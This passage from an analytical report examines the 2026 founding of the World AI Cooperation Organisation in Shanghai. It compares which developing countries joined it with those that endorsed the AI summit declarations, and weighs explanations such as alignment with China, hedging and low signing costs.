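China's legislature ratified without conditions on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision. Guo mentioned no other country that had ratified. Elsewhere, signing is easily confused with ratifying. Ethiopia's technology ministry was already describing the country's "membership" three days after the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

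WAICO was still being set up in November. According to 曹 and 孙, Guo said China was committed to advancing the preparations and promised to push for WAICO to start operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

According to SESEC, the Council can create working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and can grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. A government that is unsure about joining could therefore follow the work as an observer, and a regional body such as the African Union could do so on behalf of countries that have not signed.

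Neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry describes any specific duties for members or explains how the Council votes, who pays for the organization, how a member can leave, or how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force. Voting and funding matter most for a small country. Lesotho could block a proposal that China wants if the Council decides by consensus, but it would have much less influence if the Council decides by majority and China pays most of the costs.

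SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO's work. The first is capacity building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching countries that need AI with suppliers. The third is supporting the UN, for instance by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. China is by far the strongest AI producer among WAICO's members, so its companies would probably gain most from the matching.

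### What China offers

At the opening of WAIC 2026, Xi announced three offers that will run over five years. China will provide 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. It will let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI-based weather-warning system. It will also work with six groups to develop AI application centres: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

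China's training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each developing country if China divided them equally. That could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it will not give a country an AI industry. The offer does not include computing power, which is what many governments lack most, although the cooperation plan promises in general terms to improve access to it.

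Xi made the offers to developing countries in general, not only to WAICO's members. All African Union countries could benefit from its centre, for example, though most have not signed the agreement. A government therefore does not seem to need membership to get the training. China may still favour members when it hands out places, and some governments may have signed with that in mind.

### António Guterres and the UN

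UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony and spoke at the opening of WAIC the next day. His presence gave WAICO some prestige but did not make it a UN body or commit any UN member to it.

Guterres's own view is hard to tell from the Chinese account. The foreign ministry summarises his speech together with those of the three national leaders, without specifying who made which remark. It says that they offered congratulations, praised China's contributions and "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi". Hun Manet and Tokayev led countries that had just signed, so they had more reason than Guterres to praise the organization in those terms.

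The founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. In the Chair's Statement, China also supported the UN's own dialogue and scientific panel on AI. These commitments make an open conflict with the UN less likely, but they do not give the UN any control over WAICO's staff, budget or guidelines.

### Will the organization spread Chinese standards?

Technical standards set out how a product should work and how to test it. A country whose companies already meet a widely used standard has an advantage, because foreign competitors must adapt. Caixin Global links WAICO to Beijing's ambition to lead in global AI standards. SESEC compares WAICO's approach to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether it will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". The question is fair, although SESEC works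 for European standards interests, which compete with China's.

China's own statements give critics some support. Ma put technical guidelines first on the new body's agenda in 2025. Xi told the 2026 conference that countries should align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The Chair's Statement proposes that countries recognise each other's standards, so that a product approved in one could be sold in another without being tested again. This rule would formally treat all countries equally, but China would benefit most because it has far more AI products to export than Laos or Togo.

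China responds that WAICO is open to all countries and respects their sovereignty. The Chair's Statement says that standards should be "consensus-based, scientific, transparent and inclusive", and the published summaries contain no requirement that members adopt Chinese standards. Open membership could limit China's influence if large countries with their own interests, such as Brazil and Indonesia, take an active part.

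These assurances would not prevent countries from gradually becoming dependent on Chinese technology. Officials who train on Chinese systems may later buy them and write their rules around them, without a vote in the Council. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, which makes it harder for them to compare suppliers or propose their own standards. But a country with few AI specialists usually has to adopt foreign standards anyway, whether from China, Europe or the United States.

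The criticism is still a prediction, since WAICO does not appear to have issued any standards. Membership may also matter less than the critics assume, because China is offering the training courses, regional centres and weather system directly, and its technology could become the norm even in a country that never joins.

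## Countries that joined both, one or neither

Most of WAICO's members also take part in the summit series. Of the 37 members SESEC lists, nineteen endorsed the New Delhi declaration and eight or nine signed in Paris, as lists disagree on whether South Africa signed. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Indonesia and Kenya are the only WAICO members listed on the Seoul ministers' statement. If South Africa did sign in Paris, seventeen WAICO members appear on none of the summit texts. Two of those seventeen, Belarus and Georgia, are outside the G77.

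The next table is a new count from the published lists. It covers the 133 developing countries, excluding China, and puts a country under "summits" if it endorsed at least one of the five texts.

| Group | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Summits and WAICO | 13 | Brazil, Cambodia, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Mozambique, Myanmar, Oman, Senegal, Tajikistan, Tanzania |
| Summits only | 32 | Bangladesh, Bhutan, Bolivia, Botswana, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Djibouti, Egypt, Fiji, Gambia, Guatemala, Guyana, India, Maldives, Mauritius, Morocco, Nepal, Nigeria, Paraguay, Peru, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Seychelles, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Suriname, Thailand, Trinidad and Tobago, UAE, Uruguay |
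| WAICO only | 15 | Algeria, Brunei, Cameroon, Dominica, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Togo, Venezuela, Vietnam, Zambia |
| Neither | 71 | Argentina, Ghana, Qatar and 68 others |
| Uncertain | 2 | South Africa (WAICO, and perhaps Paris); Côte d'Ivoire (perhaps Paris) |

The largest group, more than half of all developing countries, has so far joined neither WAICO nor a summit declaration. Yet in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping describes WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South. WAICO's 38th member is unnamed, and identifying it could move one more country into a different group.

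### Are the two sets of meetings rival camps?

If developing countries were choosing between two camps, those that endorsed the New Delhi declaration should be less likely than the rest to join WAICO. Comparing the list of endorsers with the list of WAICO members is a simple way to check this.

1. Of the 133 developing countries, 41 endorsed the New Delhi declaration and 92 did not.
2. WAICO has 29 developing countries among its named members. Thirteen of them endorsed the declaration, which leaves 16 that did not.
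3. The share of endorsers that joined WAICO is 13 ÷ 41, or 32 per cent.
4. The share of non-endorsers that joined is 16 ÷ 92, or 17 per cent.

Endorsers were therefore nearly twice as likely to join as other developing countries, whereas if the countries had split into rival camps, endorsers would have been less likely to join. But the difference amounts to only about four countries. Across all developing countries, 29 of 133 joined, or 22 per cent. At that rate, about nine of the 41 endorsers would have joined, and thirteen did. The figures are thus much better evidence that endorsers did not avoid WAICO than that they were especially drawn to it.

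The other summit texts give a similar picture, though some of the numbers are tiny.

| Summit text | Developing countries on it | Of these, in WAICO | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Paris Statement, Canada's list | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Paris Statement, Icelandic copy | 17 | 5 | 29% |
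| New Delhi Declaration | 41 | 13 | 32% |
| All developing countries | 133 | 29 | 22% |

Of the summit texts, the Seoul ministers' statement would be the most likely to mark out a Western camp, because China did not endorse it and its language on severe risks is the most detailed in the series. Two of the ten developing countries that endorsed it joined WAICO, which is almost exactly the average rate.

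This does not show that endorsing a summit declaration makes a country more likely to join WAICO, because a third factor could easily produce both. Brazil and Indonesia have large foreign ministries and officials who work on AI, so they attend most international meetings on it. Haiti and Somalia have more pressing problems and are on neither list. Countries like these lower the rate of joining WAICO among the 92 non-endorsers without having rejected either side. If 30 of the 92 had no realistic prospect of joining either side, the rate among the remaining 62 would be 26 per cent, and more than half of the gap with endorsers would disappear.

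Invitations could have the same effect, because India and China will each give more encouragement to a government that both regard as important. Diplomatic ties have the opposite effect for a few countries. Guatemala and Paraguay endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but they recognise Taiwan instead of Beijing, which makes it hard for them to join a treaty body in Shanghai.

South Asia is the only region where the two lists look like opposing camps. India and five of its neighbours (Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka) endorsed the declaration, and none of them joined WAICO. Pakistan joined WAICO but did not endorse the declaration, and Afghanistan did neither. The split follows India's rivalries with Pakistan and China more closely than any dispute between the United States and China. Outside South Asia, 37 per cent of endorsers (13 of 35) joined WAICO, compared with 17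 per cent of non-endorsers.

### What governments say

Governments that joined both sides have described their WAICO membership in very general terms. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that it reflected a "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", Xinhua reported. *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026), published by the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse two days after the signing, similarly presents membership as a sign of Cambodia's "continued commitment to advancing digital transformation" and of its interest in wider cooperation on new technologies. Neither statement criticises the United States or the summits, and either could equally explain an endorsement in New Delhi.

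Pakistan, which joined only WAICO, gave a more political reason. It promised to support AI cooperation across the Global South and backed efforts to close the global divide in AI, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026). These aims are close to China's language, but the Paris signatories also made digital divides a priority, so the aims do not explain why Pakistan is missing from the summit texts. Its relations with India are a more likely reason for its absence from the New Delhi text, and it may not have had the chance to sign the earlier ones.

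Kazakhstan, a WAICO member outside the G77, also signed the Paris statement and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it evidently saw no conflict between WAICO and the summits. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said he appreciated China's leadership in setting up WAICO and thought the organization could become a leading international institution, Xinhua reported.

Brazil's business with China is the best available clue to why it joined WAICO. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) connects Brazil's membership with closer talks on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. That motive is plausible, but the Brazilian government didn't state it, and Forum Macao has an interest in good relations because it promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries. Indonesia had its coordinating minister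 for economic affairs sign, which also suggests an economic interest. Kenya's motive is harder to infer because, like Indonesia, it signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts and the Seoul ministers' statement as well as joining WAICO, and another signature from a government that signs this often is weak evidence of its reasons.

India has reasons to stay out of WAICO, whatever it says in public. It has a border dispute with China, and joining would have given it a junior role in a competitor's project. It also wants to speak for the Global South itself, and it hosted a summit on much the same themes five months before WAICO was founded.

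Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in June 2026, according to Scene Now's *Saudi Arabia Joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G7 launched the partnership, the OECD hosts it, and it has more than 40 member countries. SESEC calls WAICO the partnership's counterpart for developing countries. Saudi Arabia probably wasn't choosing the Western body over the Chinese one, because WAICO did not open for signature until the following month. Countries can also belong to both, as Brazil and Senegal do.

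Nigeria and Rwanda have not joined WAICO, though both seem natural candidates. They are active in AI diplomacy and have endorsed several summit texts, and Rwanda hosted the Kigali summit that the Paris signatories mentioned. Their absence is therefore more striking than that of a country with no AI policy. They may still join late, as Tanzania and Togo did when they signed two weeks after the ceremony.

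Statements like these are weak evidence of motive, because a government that signed to please Beijing or to get a place in a training course would probably still talk about digital transformation.

### The record at the United Nations

The UN is a useful comparison because every member state has a seat there and needs no invitation. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States had drafted. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. China's resolution on AI capacity building followed in July with more than 140 co-sponsors. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 countries must have co-sponsored both the American and the Chinese resolutions (120 + 140 − 193). The Assembly adopted both without a vote, so no country voted against either.

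The Assembly also acted by consensus in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on governing it. Members split only in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

This vote separates the United States from nearly every other country, but it does not divide developing countries by the groups in the table. No WAICO member voted against the panel or abstained. Among the developing countries that had endorsed only summit texts, Paraguay alone voted against it. Voting for the panel did not mean siding with China, since the Paris signatories had already promised to help start it and many American allies voted in favour.

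The votes for and against and the two abstentions account for 121 of the UN's 193 members, so 72 took no part. Some were probably absent, and a few may have lost their vote because they owed the UN money. If more than a third of governments can miss a vote in a building where they already have diplomats, many will also miss a declaration in New Delhi or a signing ceremony in Shanghai without meaning anything by it.

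António Guterres has encouraged WAICO without treating it as a replacement for the UN's work. Xinhua quotes him calling it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO, with 38 members, does not yet meet that standard, nor do any of the summits.

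### Why countries join

One explanation is that countries join WAICO because they are taking China's side. The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese organisation, describes world AI governance as having "two divergent paths", according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. The institute puts WAICO, open-source models and equal treatment of states on one path. It puts American export controls, the G7's process on AI and small groups that exclude most countries on the other.

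The thirteen developing countries that joined both are evidence against this reading, but they are not conclusive, because the summits are not really part of the institute's second path. China endorsed three of the summit texts. A government could resent American limits on chip exports, join WAICO for that reason and still endorse a mild declaration in New Delhi.

Many WAICO members also take part in projects that Washington leads. In January 2026, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn listed the founding members of President Trump's Board of Peace, which is unrelated to AI. Seven of them joined WAICO six months later: Belarus, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Pakistan and Vietnam are not listed on any summit text, so the AI lists alone would make them look closer to Beijing than they are. Vietnam also has a long-running dispute with China over the South China Sea.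 Some members may well be taking China's side, but alignment with China is a poor explanation for the membership as a whole.

The usual alternative is hedging, in which a state stays on good terms with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian political scientist who has written widely on hedging, treats it as a form of insurance in which the state refuses to take sides, adopts measures that offset one another and keeps a fallback. Indonesia, Cambodia and Kazakhstan fit this description fairly well, since each joined WAICO and the Board of Peace and endorsed at least two summit texts.

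Hedging explains other countries' choices less well. Cuba, Iran and Myanmar are also among the thirteen on both sides, and all three are under American sanctions. They are unlikely to have endorsed the New Delhi declaration to protect their relations with Washington, and may have done so as a courtesy to India. It is also unclear what risk a country would offset by signing both documents. The New Delhi declaration and the WAICO agreement both promise wider access to AI, and nothing known about either obliges a country to act against the other. A country that signs both may just agree with both. Hedging is a better description of some of these governments' overall foreign policy than of their presence on both AI lists.

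Governments may simply want training and technology. Khalid (2026), in *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO*, an opinion column in Pakistan Today, argues that developing countries are joining to escape dependence on Western suppliers. He writes that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the world's specialised AI data centre capacity, and that China's open models and training courses will let poorer states build systems for their own languages and laws. He also cites MAZU, the Chinese weather-warning system, which more than 40 national weather agencies already use.

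His figure on data centres weakens his argument. The two countries are presumably the United States and China, so a state that turns from American suppliers to Chinese ones still depends on one of the two. But a second supplier improves a buyer's bargaining position, and a country can leave the supplier of an open model more easily than that of a rented service, because it can keep running its copy.

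Need does not appear to have been the main reason for joining WAICO, because the poorest countries were only slightly more likely to join than other developing countries. Of the 44 countries the UN listed as least developed at the time of the signing, 11 (25 per cent) are members, compared with about 20 per cent of other developing countries, a difference of only two or three countries. Malaysia, which has a fast-growing data centre industry, joined, while most of the least developed countries did not. Need may be too simple a measure, because a government must have some AI plans before it can use foreign help. China's training places are also open to non-members, which gives countries less reason to join for them.

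The Zhongjiao institute says WAICO will have a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, which would give them a stronger reason to sign. However, SESEC's account of WAICO does not mention a fund, and Xi did not include one in the offers he announced in Shanghai.

Finally, the signatures may mean little because signing requires little of a country. In 2022 the members of the Digital Cooperation Organization, a Saudi-based group, signed a call to use AI for the benefit of people and nations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* names the signatories, and their shared signature did not predict what they would do next. Oman has since joined WAICO and signed summit texts; Pakistan has only joined WAICO; Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia have only signed summit texts; and Bahrain, Jordan and Kuwait have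 done neither.

Signing the WAICO agreement was also fairly easy, because countries could sign without sending a minister. Oman sent an undersecretary to the ceremony, according to Ameerudheen's *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (2026). Fudan University records that six of the eight countries that signed at the end of July used an ambassador or chargé d'affaires already posted to China.

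Signing commits a country to little, which explains why Iran and Israel could endorse the same text, and why joining WAICO did not stop countries from working with Washington. It does not explain why 71 developing countries have signed nothing. If signing took no effort, far more governments would be on both lists. Even a small commitment takes some official's time and a decision at home, and a government with no AI policy may not bother. This explanation and the one about diplomatic activity support each other, and together they account for more of the table than alignment or hedging does. The desire for training and technology probably matters too, but so many developing countries share it that it cannot explain why Zambia joined WAICO and Ghana did not.
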